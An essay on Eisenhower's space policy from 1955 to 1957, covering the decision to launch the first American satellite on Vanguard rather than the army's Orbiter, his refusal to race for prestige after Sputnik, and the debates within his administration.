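# Eisenhower's refusal to race for prestige in space, 1955–1961

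## What Eisenhower was asked to race for

Dwight D. Eisenhower, a Republican and a retired five-star general, was president of the United States from January 1953 to January 1961. In October 1957, nine months into his second term, the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite into orbit. Members of Congress, newspaper editors and officers of the armed services pressed him to respond with a hurried effort to catch up and win. Eisenhower gave them part of what they wanted, but he declined to pursue every "first" in space, put missiles and spy satellites ahead of impressive flights, and tried to keep the federal budget in balance. His opponents accused him of letting the country fall behind, and the Democrats repeated that charge in the 1960 presidential campaign.

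The satellite, Sputnik 1, was a polished metal sphere 58 cm across with four long antennas. NASA's *Sputnik*, a web history for the fiftieth anniversary of the launch, gives its weight as 83.6 kg. It went round the earth in a little over an hour and a half, at about 18,000 miles an hour, and its radio beeped on two frequencies. The beeps would vary with the temperature and pressure inside the sphere but carried no other information. The satellite had no camera or weapon, and nobody on the ground could send it commands. The radio went silent after about three weeks, and the sphere burned up in the atmosphere on 4 January 1958.

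The makers of Sputnik 1 wanted the public to notice it. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer, had planned a heavier scientific satellite, but in January 1957 he proposed launching small ones first to beat the Americans into orbit, according to the chronology on Orbital Focus, a spaceflight reference site. The Space Review's *Sputnik remembered* recounts that he wanted even "the most dilapidated receiver" to pick up the signal. Late in the work he asked for a sphere a metre wide, fearing that people would not be able to see the smaller one with the naked eye, but his engineers talked him out of it because the change threatened the launch date. A Soviet magazine for radio amateurs, with a circulation of about 200,000, printed the frequencies in advance. Sputnik 1 was therefore close to a pure *space spectacular*, a flight valued mainly for being first or for impressing the public, and much less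 for its scientific or military use. Eisenhower's description of it to reporters as "one small ball" was accurate but omitted this purpose.

### Why a satellite looked like a weapon

The rocket that launched Sputnik frightened people more than the satellite did. Korolev's R-7 was an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), able to carry a nuclear warhead from the Soviet Union to the United States. It had made its first successful long-range test on 21 August 1957, six weeks before the Sputnik launch.

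Reaching orbit takes more speed than sending a warhead to a distant target, so a rocket that can launch a satellite can also serve as a long-range missile. An object stays in low orbit if it moves sideways at just under 8 km a second, because the earth's surface then curves away as fast as the object falls. A warhead needs about 7 km a second to reach a target 10,000 km away, which leaves the rocket some power to carry a heavier load. The second Soviet satellite, launched in November with a dog on board, weighed more than half a ton. Putting it up took at least 500,000 pounds of thrust, enough to send an ICBM 5,000 miles, according to *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter of the Cornell University Press book *Eisenhower for Our Time* (2024).

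A weapon needs more than speed, though. Its warhead has to fit on the rocket, survive the heat of re-entry and come down close to its target. The same chapter reports that Soviet warheads were still too large for the nose cone and that Soviet guidance lagged behind American guidance. Sputnik tested none of these things because it did not have to come down at a chosen place. Even the rocket's great thrust was partly a sign of weakness. Soviet engineers could not yet make small instruments or light alloys, so they needed a very big rocket.

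Eisenhower stressed this point at his first press conference after the launch, on 9 October. The Soviet government had announced that its August missile landed in the target area. Eisenhower (1957), in *The President's News Conference*, replied that "you can make target areas the size you please". He granted that the launch proved the rocket had very powerful thrust, "and that is important". His reading of the evidence was sound but hard to convey to a public that could hear the satellite on the radio.

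### Satellites, missiles and spying from orbit

In 1957 Eisenhower's government was running separate programmes for science, nuclear missiles and espionage, each with its own purpose and measure of success, although Americans spoke of a single race with the Soviet Union.

The scientific satellite was part of the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research effort from July 1957 to December 1958, when scientists expected solar activity to peak. The United States and the Soviet Union had both promised to launch satellites during it. The American one, Vanguard, used a new rocket that the Naval Research Laboratory was developing separately from the military missiles. By Eisenhower's account, its approved budget had grown from $22 million to $110 million as the scientists asked for better instruments and tracking stations. The satellite was meant to measure radiation, temperature and the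 like, and those measurements would be as useful to science in March as in October. Eisenhower told the press that the scientists he had consulted were "pleased rather than chagrined" that somebody had shown a satellite would stay up.

The missile program was far larger. American spending on missiles rose from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957, and they had the government's top priority, which Eisenhower pointed out the satellite had never had. The air force was developing two ICBMs, Atlas and Titan, and the services were working on several shorter-range missiles. Until these were ready, the country relied on the long-range bombers of the Strategic Air Command to deter an attack. Success meant having enough weapons that could survive a first strike and reach their targets in response. A delay of a few months mattered only if the Soviet Union could use that time to attack, and Eisenhower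 did not think it could. His critics thought it might, and their fear grew into the "missile gap", a Soviet lead in ICBMs that turned out not to exist.

The public knew almost nothing about the spying. Since 1956 American U-2 aircraft had been photographing the Soviet Union from about 70,000 feet, violating Soviet airspace, and Eisenhower admitted that he would have considered similar flights over the United States an act of war. A reconnaissance satellite, which photographs or listens to another country's territory from orbit, could provide the same pictures without that danger if other governments accepted "freedom of space", the principle that a satellite may pass over any country without permission. The air force was already developing one, called WS-117L. This use of space interested Eisenhower most, but he could not say so publicly. When a reporter asked him on 9 October whether satellites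 would matter for surveillance, he answered that the time for that was "a long ways off". A NASA monograph on the agency's origins records that he had been asking his own officials about a reconnaissance satellite the day before.

The lateness of the American satellite was poor evidence about American missiles, because the administration had deliberately kept Vanguard off the military rockets. The two were easy to confuse because the Soviet Union had used one rocket for both purposes. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told the *New York Times* that the United States plainly had no ICBM, since otherwise it would have launched a satellite with it. Senator Stuart Symington similarly called Sputnik "more proof of growing Communist superiority in the all-important missile field". Both men assumed that a country's satellites and missiles advance together.

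### Prestige and being first

Prestige is a country's standing in the eyes of others, as distinct from its military or economic strength. A space flight can raise a country's prestige even if it adds nothing to that strength. A secret satellite can make a country stronger, but it brings no prestige because others don't know about it.

Being first is what economists call a *positional good*, meaning that its worth lies in rank and one country's gain in rank is another's loss. If two governments both double their spending on schools, more children get taught, but if both double their spending on reaching the Moon, still only one can land first. Some of the loser's money will have bought useful rockets and science, but the extra it spent to go faster will have been lost.

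Firsts are also easy to invent. The first animal went into orbit a month after the first satellite, and a first probe to the Moon and a first man in space would follow. A government that sets out to win them all has no natural place to stop, and one that wins a single round may hold the lead for only a few weeks. The other programmes were useful whether or not the United States was first. A photograph of a Soviet missile base is just as useful if the Soviet Union photographed an American one earlier, and a bomber force that can retaliate deters an attack whichever side built its bombers first.

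Prestige in space may still have mattered. If leaders of other countries chose their alliances partly by who seemed to be winning, a string of Soviet firsts would have harmed the United States. Eisenhower partly conceded this when he brought up the view that the Soviets had gained a great psychological advantage and said that "in the political sense that is possibly true". He also admitted that he and his advisers had discussed this advantage more than once before the launch. So he had considered the prestige of going first and had not thought it a good enough reason to hurry. According to *Ike's Wise Restrained Response to Sputnik*, an admiring History News Network essay, his formula for earning the world's respect was a healthy economy and a sense of balance.

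### A long contest and a limited purse

Eisenhower held these views before Sputnik. He often spoke of "the long pull" and expected the Cold War to last about half a century, a fairly accurate guess. He thought the United States would win if its economy stayed strong throughout.

He had built his defence policy on this in 1953. That October the National Security Council (NSC), where he settled security policy with his senior officials, argued over a draft. According to *A New Look for National Security*, another chapter of the Cornell book, one group held that Soviet hostility was the only threat to the United States and that the country must meet it regardless of cost. Another held that there were two threats, the Soviet Union and the damage that decades of arms spending could do to the American economy and way of life. Eisenhower proposed compromise wording, which the National Security Council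 (1953) adopted in the paper numbered NSC 162/2. It required the United States to meet the Soviet threat without seriously weakening its economy or undermining its institutions. Eisenhower called this balance the "Great Equation".

The policy became known as the New Look. It relied more on nuclear weapons, which were cheap for the destruction they threatened, and aimed to use fewer troops. Military spending still came to 9 per cent of the country's output in 1960, but the policy limited what the services could ask for. The reasons were political as much as financial. Eisenhower told his advisers in July 1953 that if a government demands more from a free people, year after year, than they want to give, it can get it only by imposing more and more controls, until the country becomes a "garrison state" and loses the liberty it was arming to protect.

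Eisenhower also distrusted the *crash programme*, an effort given extra money and priority so that it finishes as fast as possible, whatever the harm to other programmes. A crash programme makes sense when something must be ready by a fixed date. The National Security Council expressly noted that the policy in NSC 162/2 did not contemplate such a date for readiness for war. Nicholas Sambaluk's *The Other Space Race* (2015) traces Eisenhower's space policy to this same preference for a "long-haul" effort over "crash technology programs", according to a review by Jeremy Grunert. After Sputnik, General Andrew Goodpaster, Eisenhower's close aide, remembered a "tremendous flood" of proposals for crash programmes.

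Eisenhower's critics recognised that his argument from economy carried much less weight against a faster satellite than against proposals to add billions of dollars a year to the defence budget. All of Vanguard was to cost about $110 million, while the government, by Eisenhower's own figure, was spending $5.2 billion a year on military research and development, so he could have afforded to hurry. If he was right not to, the reasons must lie in the priority of missiles, the wish to keep the project civilian, and what he hoped to do in orbit later.

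### The people in the dispute

Three officials on Eisenhower's side appear throughout this report. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, handled both satellites and missiles and saw early that Sputnik had helped the case for freedom of space. James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became the president's first full-time science adviser in November 1957. Keith Glennan, a university president from Cleveland, was the first head of the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), the civilian space agency that Eisenhower and Congress created in 1958.

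Eisenhower's chief critics were Senate Democrats, all of whom had presidential ambitions. Lyndon Johnson of Texas, the majority leader, ran the Senate's inquiry into satellites and missiles and told his colleagues that the winners of the race for space would be "masters of infinity". Stuart Symington of Missouri, who had been the first secretary of the air force, blamed missile delays on Eisenhower's thrift. John F. Kennedy of Massachusetts campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and won the presidency.

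### What "refusing to race" meant

Eisenhower did not literally refuse to race. He spent heavily on missiles and signed the law that set up NASA, and the United States had successfully launched 31 satellites by the end of 1960. He also responded to what the Soviet Union did. On 8 October 1957, four days after Sputnik, he asked for the army to get a rocket ready to launch an American satellite, which the NASA monograph lists among his "modest steps to counter the Soviet propaganda victory". The next day he told reporters that Sputnik did not worry him "one iota". Under pressure, he also accepted about $2 billion of extra defence spending that he thought unnecessary.

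Eisenhower refused only to let the Soviet timetable set the American one, and to accept "they may do it first" as a sufficient reason to pay for a flight. Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, told the White House in the week of the Sputnik launch that "we cannot constantly change our program with every action by the Russians". Under that rule, the government could justify paying for a satellite that gathered data or photographed missile bases, or for a rocket that strengthened the deterrent, but not for a flight whose main use was to be first. Eisenhower still held this view after he left office. When Kennedy committed the country to landing men on the Moon within the decade, Eisenhower privately criticised the plan as staking the country's prestige and resources on an expensive "stunt".

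## The first satellite, 1955–1957: accepting the risk of coming second

More than two years before Sputnik flew, Eisenhower's advisers weighed the prestige of launching the first satellite. They had come to the subject through their worry about a surprise nuclear attack.

### A small satellite as a legal test

In the spring of 1954 Eisenhower told a group of scientific advisers that he feared another Pearl Harbor, this time with nuclear weapons, and asked what science could do about it. James Killian chaired the resulting Technological Capabilities Panel, which reported in February 1955 on missiles, radar warning and intelligence. Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera, led the intelligence work. The historian R. Cargill Hall (1992), in *The Origins of U.S. Space Policy*, highlights two of the intelligence proposals. One was the U-2 aircraft, which Eisenhower had approved while the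 panel was still working. The other was to start at once on a small scientific satellite that would fly above every country's airspace and so establish freedom of space for later military satellites.

A government may shoot down an aircraft that enters its airspace, but in 1955 no treaty defined how high airspace went. Unlike an aircraft, a satellite cannot stay on one side of a border, because the earth turns beneath its orbit and each circuit takes it over a new strip of countries. If the United States asked those countries for permission, it would concede that they could refuse. If it launched without asking and nobody protested, it would have a precedent, and few governments were likely to protest about a tiny satellite that measured the upper atmosphere.

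Paul Kecskemeti had suggested much the same in October 1950, according to Invention & Technology's *How America Chose Not To Beat Sputnik Into Space*. Kecskemeti, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the air force, expected Soviet leaders to treat a camera in orbit as a grave threat. He proposed first launching an "experimental" satellite with no camera, in an orbit around the equator, well clear of Soviet territory.

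None of this called for speed. Killian thought the military observation satellite a "peripheral project" and, by Hall's account, would not actively support it until after Sputnik. The air force did not plan to have it fully operational until the third quarter of 1963. A precedent set in 1958 would have served as well as one set in 1957, and it hardly mattered which country set it.

### NSC 5520 and the prestige of being first

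American scientists' request for a satellite during the International Geophysical Year reached Eisenhower in March 1955. He was interested but hesitated. According to NASA's *Seeking Government Support for a Satellite Program*, he wondered how Congress and taxpayers would react to the country spending millions on information and then giving it away, including to communist governments. Donald Quarles, then assistant secretary of defense for research and development, favoured going ahead. His staff's evaluation went to the National Security Council, whose planners circulated a draft policy, NSC 5520, on 20 May.

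The National Security Council's *Implications of the Soviet Earth Satellite for U.S. Security* (1957) reproduces the paper, with some passages blanked out. The planners believed that the Defense Department could orbit a satellite of 5 to 10 pounds in 1957 or 1958 by adapting existing rocket parts, for about $20 million. They proposed a programme to be ready by 1958, provided it did not materially delay other major defence programmes. They would put the satellite under international auspices only if the United States did nothing to imply that it needed prior consent from the countries beneath the orbit. The Council endorsed the plan on 26 May and expressly ruled out any interruption of work on ballistic missiles. Eisenhower approved it the next day.

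The plan posed only a mild legal test. A rocket fired from Florida would carry the satellite over almost everything between 35 degrees north and 35 degrees south, a band that ends roughly at the Soviet Union's southern edge. The planners counted the number of countries in that band as a drawback, since it might mean more diplomacy. They did not mention that the satellite would miss the Soviet Union, whose objection mattered most.

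In May 1955, Eisenhower's officials told him in secret that the first country to launch a satellite would gain "considerable prestige and psychological benefits". They added that foreign governments would see the connection with ICBMs, and that some might become less determined to resist communist threats if the Soviet Union launched first. Eisenhower's critics made the same argument in October 1957, apparently without knowing that his own officials had already made it.

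Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to the president, went further in a letter annexed to the paper. He wrote of "the costly consequences of allowing the Russian initiative to outrun ours" and called the satellite "a race that we cannot afford to lose". He wanted the American plan made public quickly, in case the Soviet government undercut it by announcing, truthfully or not, a launch of its own. He also saw that a small, simple satellite would soon lose its effect if the Soviets followed it with a better one, so he asked for work on a more advanced model at the same time.

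Eisenhower took the advice about publicity. His press secretary, James Hagerty, announced the programme on 29 July (*Statement by James C. Hagerty*, 1955), before anyone had chosen a rocket, because intelligence reports suggested that the Soviet Union might announce a satellite first. The Moscow press announced a Soviet satellite four days later, and the *New York Herald Tribune* reported a Soviet physicist as saying that it would be launched in 1957 and be much bigger than the American one.

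Rockefeller had described a race, but the Council funded a satellite to be launched by the end of the Geophysical Year, in December 1958. This deadline did not depend on when the Soviet Union might be ready. A launch in the last week of that month would have fully met the Council's terms, even if the Soviet Union had launched first.

After Sputnik, Eisenhower told reporters that "no one ever suggested" a race to him. American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air* quotes this remark together with his admission about the psychological advantage. But Rockefeller had suggested one, using the word "race", in a paper that Eisenhower approved. Eisenhower can hardly have missed the point, because in May 1957 he reminded the Council how strongly NSC 5520 had stressed prestige.

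### Vanguard or Orbiter

Quarles appointed eight civilian scientists to compare the services' rival plans. Their chairman was Homer Stewart of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. NASA's *Selecting a Satellite Plan* gives the offers as they stood in the summer of 1955:

| | Air force | Army, with the Office of Naval Research | Naval Research Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | Atlas, an ICBM still in development | Redstone, a missile already in flight tests | An improved Viking, a research rocket |
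| Satellite | 150 pounds | 5 pounds at first | 40 pounds, later cut to 21.5 |
| Estimated cost | $16.35 million | $17.7 million | $12 million |
| Promised date | Atlas flights from January 1958 | January 1957, if approved at once | 18 months from the start |

The air force admitted that a satellite would compete with the ICBM for launching sites, engines and skilled people, so the committee soon shelved the Atlas plan, which left two other plans.

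The army's plan, Orbiter, came from Wernher von Braun, who had developed the V-2 missile for Nazi Germany and now built rockets for the United States. He proposed stacking clusters of small solid-fuel rockets on top of a Redstone missile. Drew Ex Machina's *America's First Satellite Almost* (2015) recounts that many people expected Orbiter to fly before any competitor because the hardware already existed. The Naval Research Laboratory had a less finished rocket but a much better satellite, with miniature instruments and a radio tracking system called Minitrack. Orbiter's designers had at first planned to track their five-pound satellite by telescope.

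The committee voted on 3 August. Three members chose the laboratory's plan, which became Vanguard, and two, Stewart and Clifford Furnas, chose Orbiter. Two more said they were not missile experts and joined the larger side, making the vote five to two. The eighth member, the astronomer Robert McMath, was ill. NASA reports a rumour that he would have voted for Orbiter. If he had, the others would have been split three to three, and the two undecided members might well have chosen Orbiter too.

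The majority's reasons were largely technical. Their preferred rocket had three stages to Orbiter's four and no clusters of motors, which they thought less reliable than single ones. It was also smaller, and so cheaper to keep using, and had more room for growth. They also wanted to keep the scientific project separate from the weapons. Stewart and Furnas replied that the Redstone was already being tested and had power to spare, while the Viking design left almost no margin for error. With a deadline at the end of 1958, Stewart preferred to use things "that already had some development history". Furnas later said that the committee would have liked to put the navy's instruments on the army's rocket, but the services guarded their money and information so jealously that its members decided it would be easier to reach space than to get them to cooperate.

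The army appealed. Major General Leslie Simon of the Ordnance Corps wrote on 15 August that an Orbiter could make its first attempt at orbit in January 1957, about when the Soviet Union might be ready, and that "U.S. prestige dictates that every effort should be made" to launch by then. Quarles asked the committee to look again. Milton Rosen, who ran the Viking plan, privately expected to need thirty months, but his competitors were promising eighteen and the Viking's manufacturer thought eighteen possible, so under pressure he agreed to that figure. The committee stood by its decision, and the Defense Department notified the services on 9 September. The first Vanguard satellite reached orbit in March 1958, thirty months later, as Rosen had privately expected.

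The scientists who made this choice had seen neither NSC 5520 nor Rockefeller's letter. They had been told to treat the satellite as a scientific project without political significance, so their task in July did not include considering the prestige of being first, which the Council had discussed in May. Simon raised it again in August, but his argument carried little weight given Rosen's estimate of eighteen months. Eighteen months from September 1955 was March 1957, half a year before Sputnik. Given the estimates they had, the committee members had no reason to think that choosing Vanguard meant coming second.

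### The Jupiter-C and its dummy stage

Von Braun soon had another chance to launch a satellite. In November 1955 the Defense Department approved Jupiter, an army missile with a range of 1,500 miles, and his team needed a rocket to test how the missile's nose cone would withstand the heat of re-entry. They used the Jupiter-C, a Redstone with solid-fuel upper stages, which closely resembled Orbiter. According to Astronautix's *Chronology*, the army told the defense secretary's office in the spring of 1956 that it could try to orbit a small satellite in January 1957. It repeated the offer through 1956 and 1957, and the Defense Department kept refusing.

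The first Jupiter-C was ready to launch at Cape Canaveral on 20 September 1956. Shortly before the launch, Major General John Medaris, von Braun's commander, telephoned von Braun and ordered him to check in person that the fourth stage was not live. It was a dummy. According to Spaceline's *Jupiter C Fact Sheet*, the army had ballasted it with sand. The three live stages carried it to a height of 682 miles, and it came down more than 3,300 miles away, both records at the time.

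On 31 January 1958 a rocket almost identical to the one flown in 1956, but with a working fourth stage, launched Explorer 1, the first American satellite. The army could therefore have made a serious attempt about a year before Sputnik, though it is less certain that the attempt would have succeeded. The 1956 flight proved that three stages would fire in sequence, but nobody tested that year whether the team could turn the upper stages level with the ground at the top of the climb and then fire the fourth in the right direction, as reaching orbit required.

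The Defense Department had several reasons to say no. Vanguard was the approved programme, a second one would have cost more money, and the Jupiter-C belonged to a missile project, which NSC 5520 protected from interference. Time's *Project Vanguard*, published soon after Sputnik, quoted a planetarium director who called the 1955 choice an "astonishing piece of stupidity". The magazine itself thought the decision had looked sensible at the time, since the United States had promised to share its Geophysical Year results with everyone, including the Soviet Union, and wanted no secret missiles involved. Secrecy probably mattered less than *Time* supposed. NASA points out that the Stewart Committee expected the guidance system to be secret whichever rocket it chose, and so hardly discussed the issue.

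The argument that a satellite attempt would delay missile work also weakened. By August 1957 the third Jupiter-C flight had solved the nose-cone problem and left the army with spare rockets. Warnings about the Soviet programme were accumulating, and Time complained that they seemed to make no impression on policymakers. In July 1957 Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, advised Quarles that the Soviet Union was probably capable of launching a satellite that year. For the last two months before Sputnik, then, the administration had been warned, and the army could have tried for orbit without delaying its nose-cone tests.

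The National Security Council discussed the satellite again on 10 May 1957, five months before Sputnik. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 322d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) shows that the meeting was mostly about Vanguard's rising cost. Eisenhower was annoyed that the scientists had begun to "gold-plate" the satellite before proving that they could orbit anything. He said prestige depended on getting a satellite into orbit, whatever instruments it carried, and asked whether a simpler one would be easier to launch. Dulles warned that the Soviets would have a propaganda weapon if they succeeded and the United States had not even tried. Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, remarked that the programme had "too many promoters and no bankers". Eisenhower decided to continue on the existing scale and to ask Congress for the money. He also concluded from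 the 1955 announcement that the government should avoid bragging until the satellite had worked.

In the printed record of that meeting, nobody proposed speeding up the work or using the army's rocket, and nobody suggested that letting the Soviets go first might be convenient. Eisenhower wanted the prestige of a satellite, though he already thought it cost too much.

### Did Washington choose to lose?

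A popular version of the story, told in Invention & Technology, holds that the scientific satellite was a cover for the spy satellites, and that launching it on a missile built by Wernher von Braun, a former Nazi engineer, would have made the cover too obvious. In this version, Washington therefore picked Vanguard, held von Braun back and let the Soviet Union establish the right of overflight.

Hall claims more narrowly that the Geophysical Year satellite was a "stalking horse to establish the precedent of overflight in space" for later military satellites. The evidence for this is good. The Killian panel recommended a small satellite for that purpose, and the planners wrote the principle of freedom of space into NSC 5520, along with the rule against seeking consent. In 1956 the administration also kept its officials from discussing space flight in public, to avoid starting an international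 argument about the principle. This explains why the government wanted a scientific satellite, but not why the Stewart Committee preferred the Viking to the Redstone or why the United States came second.

Walter McDougall, a historian who worked from the first declassified Council papers in the 1980s, speculated that the wish for a civilian-looking rocket had guided the committee, and that the administration cared enough about the precedent to knowingly risk a Soviet first. In his account, the administration still preferred to launch first, but not enough to do everything possible to beat the Soviets.

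Michael Neufeld, a historian of rocketry, has challenged the first of these suggestions. He concluded from newly declassified minutes and the committee's own papers that overflight had little or no influence on the choice of Vanguard. The strongest evidence concerns Quarles, one of the firmest believers in the legal plan. On 16 August 1955, Quarles argued in his own policy committee for launching the laboratory's satellite on the army's rocket, and he nearly overturned the vote. He would hardly have done that if he had thought a Redstone would spoil the precedent. Stewart admitted in 1960 that some members had disliked using a launcher descended from a Nazi weapon, but he said this had little effect on the result.

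Dwayne Day, another historian, agrees with Hall that overflight mattered to Quarles and the officials above him, up to the president. Day's work leaves open how much it mattered compared with science and prestige. In *Invitation to Struggle*, Day describes the history of civil and military space work as "one of competing interests, priorities, and justifications" in which two administrations only gradually decided who should do what. That description fits the muddle of August 1955 better than the idea of a plan does. The civilian disguise was also rather thin. The historian Roger Launius told SpaceNews that the navy ran Vanguard, and that the rocket suited Eisenhower because it was too weak to carry a warhead and so did not interfere with the missile programs.

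Neufeld's evidence about Quarles stops in the summer of 1955, and the refusals of 1956 and 1957 are harder to explain. Concern for the legal precedent, the cost, the protection of the missile programme, rivalry between the services and reluctance to reopen a settled question may each have contributed. To show that the government meant to lose, a historian would need a document from those years in which an official turned the army down because a Soviet first would be welcome. Nobody has produced one, and few historians have taken up the idea. The absence of such a document isn't conclusive, since officials may not have written such things down, and censors removed parts of the documents they released.

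What officials wrote at the time suggests that they did not plan to let the Soviets go first. The CIA's *U.S. Scientific Satellite Program (NSC 5520)*, a comment from October 1956, still includes prestige among the programme's objectives, and in May 1957 Eisenhower agreed to finish the programme at more than five times the first cost estimate. Quarles did tell the president after Sputnik that the Soviets had done the United States a "good turn" over freedom of space, but this does not show that he had sought that benefit beforehand.

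Eisenhower and his advisers knew that being first had value, and by the summer of 1957 they knew that the United States might not be. They still chose not to launch a satellite on the army's rocket, because they ranked the satellite below the missiles and saw no reason to abandon an orderly scientific programme. When they considered the effects of coming second, they thought almost entirely about opinion abroad. The planners in 1955 worried about the resolve of friendly governments, Rockefeller about "peoples everywhere", and Dulles about Soviet propaganda. None of them warned Eisenhower that alarm among Americans would be a problem.

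## Autumn 1957: refusing crash programmes in space and defence

Public alarm about Sputnik took several days to build. On the evening of Friday 4 October, some Americans went outside to look for a moving point of light while others, as NASA recounts, stayed in to watch the premiere of a television comedy. Newspaper editors reacted faster. According to American Heritage's *Ike Shrugged Off Sputnik*, they ran headlines in a size they normally saved for events like Pearl Harbor, and *Newsweek* threw away 1.3 million printed covers about new cars. Eisenhower refused Senator Symington's demand for a special session of Congress. He also declined to make a televised speech, which he thought would look alarmist, and waited for a press conference on 9 October.

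### The first week

The day after Sputnik's launch, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles (1957) drafted an official response, *Draft Statements on the Soviet Satellite*. He granted that the launch mattered technically but warned against exaggerating its importance, since it involved no basic discovery and the value of a satellite to mankind would long remain "highly problematical". He argued that the Soviet Union had come first because it had taken over the German rocket base at Peenemünde and because a despotic government can direct a whole people's effort to one end. Such governments, he wrote, could often produce "spectacular accomplishments" without proving that their system was better. The White House never issued the draft, but Eisenhower used much of it on 9 October.

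On the morning of 8 October Eisenhower met defence officials and scientists. According to the National Archives' note on the *Memorandum of Conference with President Eisenhower on October 8, 1957* (1957), they worried less about the Soviet scientific advance than about growing competition in high technology. When Eisenhower asked about reports that the army could already have launched a satellite, Quarles confirmed that a Redstone could have done it a year or more earlier. Eisenhower wanted the army's rocket ready as a backup for Vanguard, but he felt that a sudden change of approach would belie the attitude the government had taken all along.

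Quarles added that the Russians had done the United States a good turn "unintentionally, in establishing the concept of freedom of international space". The Soviet government had sent Sputnik over other countries without asking, so it could hardly object when an American satellite crossed its own territory.

At the press conference the first reporter asked what the president would do about the Soviet satellite and missile. Eisenhower replied with a history of the Vanguard budget and said nobody had ever asked for "one nickel" to speed the programme up. Another reporter asked whether the scientists had been wrong not to see a race. Eisenhower said no, because a satellite built for science did not need to be first. Asked about Khrushchev's boast that bombers now belonged in museums, he said missiles would replace bombers gradually, as cost and accuracy allowed.

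He also told the reporters that the Russians had captured "all of the German scientists" at Peenemünde, which was wrong. The best known of them, including von Braun, had fled west and were working for the US Army. American Heritage adds that the Soviet Union had by then sent most of its Germans home, and that a Soviet-designed rocket launched Sputnik. Eisenhower's biographer Stephen Ambrose ranked the session among the most hostile of his presidency. Much of what Eisenhower said was accurate, but he kept explaining how the government had managed a science project when the reporters were asking whether the country was in danger.

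### Larson asks for the next breakthrough

According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1957), Allen Dulles told a private meeting the next day, 10 October, that the launch had not surprised his analysts. They had estimated a year earlier that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite at any time after November 1957. He described the launch as one of three propaganda moves, with the August missile test and a recent hydrogen bomb test, and thought Moscow was aiming its claims for communist science mainly at poor countries. Christian Herter, standing in for the secretary of state, called the first reactions abroad "pretty somber", though most allies had stayed firm.

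Quarles repeated his point about overflight, saying that Sputnik had passed over practically every nation and none had yet protested. He acknowledged that Soviet rocketry was more advanced than the Pentagon had believed. He also reported a Soviet offer to carry American instruments on a later Sputnik, and said the Defense Department was looking for a good reason to refuse. American instruments were better, so the United States would give away more than it got.

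Eisenhower joked that he was starting to feel numb on the subject of satellites, but he asked whether American prestige would suffer if the American satellite flew lower than Sputnik and came down sooner, as it might. Quarles answered that the American satellite would carry better equipment and teach scientists more. This did not address prestige, but Eisenhower did not press the point.

Detlev Bronk of the National Academy of Sciences worried that American scientists would be drawn into a race to do everything before the Russians did. Eisenhower agreed. He said that everybody in the room would soon face reporters and congressional committees, and that the most important thing was to say the existing programme was "a good plan" and they would stick to it. He had already hedged that plan two days earlier, when he asked for the army to prepare a second rocket.

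Arthur Larson then made the case for racing, though he said first that he wasn't sure he believed it. He ran the US Information Agency, which handled American publicity abroad. He argued that the country should not panic over one satellite, but that losing to the Russians repeatedly would do tremendous damage over time. He said it should plan to achieve some of the next great breakthroughs first, suggested a manned satellite or reaching the Moon, and asked whether anyone had such plans.

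Eisenhower replied that he could hardly disagree with Larson if the Soviets were to win every time. But he said the United States could not set up a vast programme of basic research in areas it knew nothing about and then try to outdo the Russians in every part of it. Above all, he said, the country had to keep a military posture that the Russians would respect.

Eisenhower gave good reasons why the country could not have all of the next firsts, but Larson had asked for only some of them. The government could have picked one distant goal that suited American strengths and let the others go. When Larson repeated his plea, Bronk suggested publicising American cancer research instead, and Robert Cutler, the president's national security assistant, wondered whether they should have announced a successful 3,500-mile missile flight. Nobody took up the manned satellite or the Moon. The Council recorded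 Eisenhower's view that the satellite programme under NSC 5520 was well reasoned and that officials should adhere to it.

The cabinet heard the same case on 18 October. The Eisenhower Foundation's *Eisenhower Administration Reviews the U.S. Satellite Program* (1957) summarises the minutes. John Hagen, the head of Vanguard, described the planned experiments, including those on cosmic rays and meteorology, and said the main satellite would be launched the following March, after test satellites. Quarles warned the cabinet against judging relative military strength by the satellite alone and said that the American programme would stay on schedule. He also mentioned overflight, for the third time in ten days. He could not use that argument as freely in public, because boasting that Sputnik had cleared the way for American spy satellites would have provoked the protests he was glad to have avoided.

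### "An outer-space basketball game"

Some of Eisenhower's aides turned his position into jokes. Sherman Adams, his chief of staff, said the administration had no interest in "an outer-space basketball game". Others dismissed Sputnik as a "useless hunk of iron", according to the National Archives' *Eisenhower Sputnik Conference Memo*.

Adams was restating the president's policy. But Foster Dulles had been careful to call the launch important before he called it overrated, and the jokes left out its importance. To someone who feared that the same rocket could carry a hydrogen bomb, they suggested that the White House either did not understand the danger or did not care.

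Vice President Richard Nixon thought the basketball remark "wrong in substance and disastrous in terms of public opinion". He told an audience in San Francisco that the country could make no greater mistake than to dismiss Sputnik as a stunt. In private, American Heritage reports, he urged Eisenhower to say that money was no object in the contest between freedom and slavery. Eisenhower ignored the advice and warned against a "hasty and extraordinary effort under the impetus of sudden fear". Nixon was probably right about public opinion, but if Eisenhower had said that money was no object, he would have given up his best reason for refusing any particular request.

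### The dog, the explosion and Explorer 1

On 3 November the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 2, in time for the fortieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution. It carried the dog Laika, with enough oxygen for ten days and no plan to bring her back, but she died sooner because the temperature control failed. A second launch within a month made the first look less like luck, and the satellite weighed half a ton, far more than the planned American ones. Soviet spokesmen began to hint at sending people into space.

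Eisenhower went on television four days later. That morning he had complained to the National Security Council that there were so many details to consider for the speech that he could hardly fit them together. He told viewers that the free world was stronger militarily than the communist countries and announced that James Killian would become his science adviser. He also displayed the nose cone of a Jupiter-C, as a photograph in NASA's monograph shows. The cone had come back from space intact, which was evidence that an American warhead could survive re-entry, but displaying it was less dramatic than putting a dog in orbit.

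Eisenhower gave a second speech in Oklahoma City on 13 November, mostly about scientific education and the cost of defence. He promised to put security ahead of a balanced budget if he had to choose, but wanted to raise as much of the new money as possible by cutting or postponing other programmes. The appeal for education led to the National Defense Education Act of 1958, which paid for school laboratories, textbooks and student loans. The act could not produce rockets in time to answer Sputnik, but it suited Eisenhower's long-term approach.

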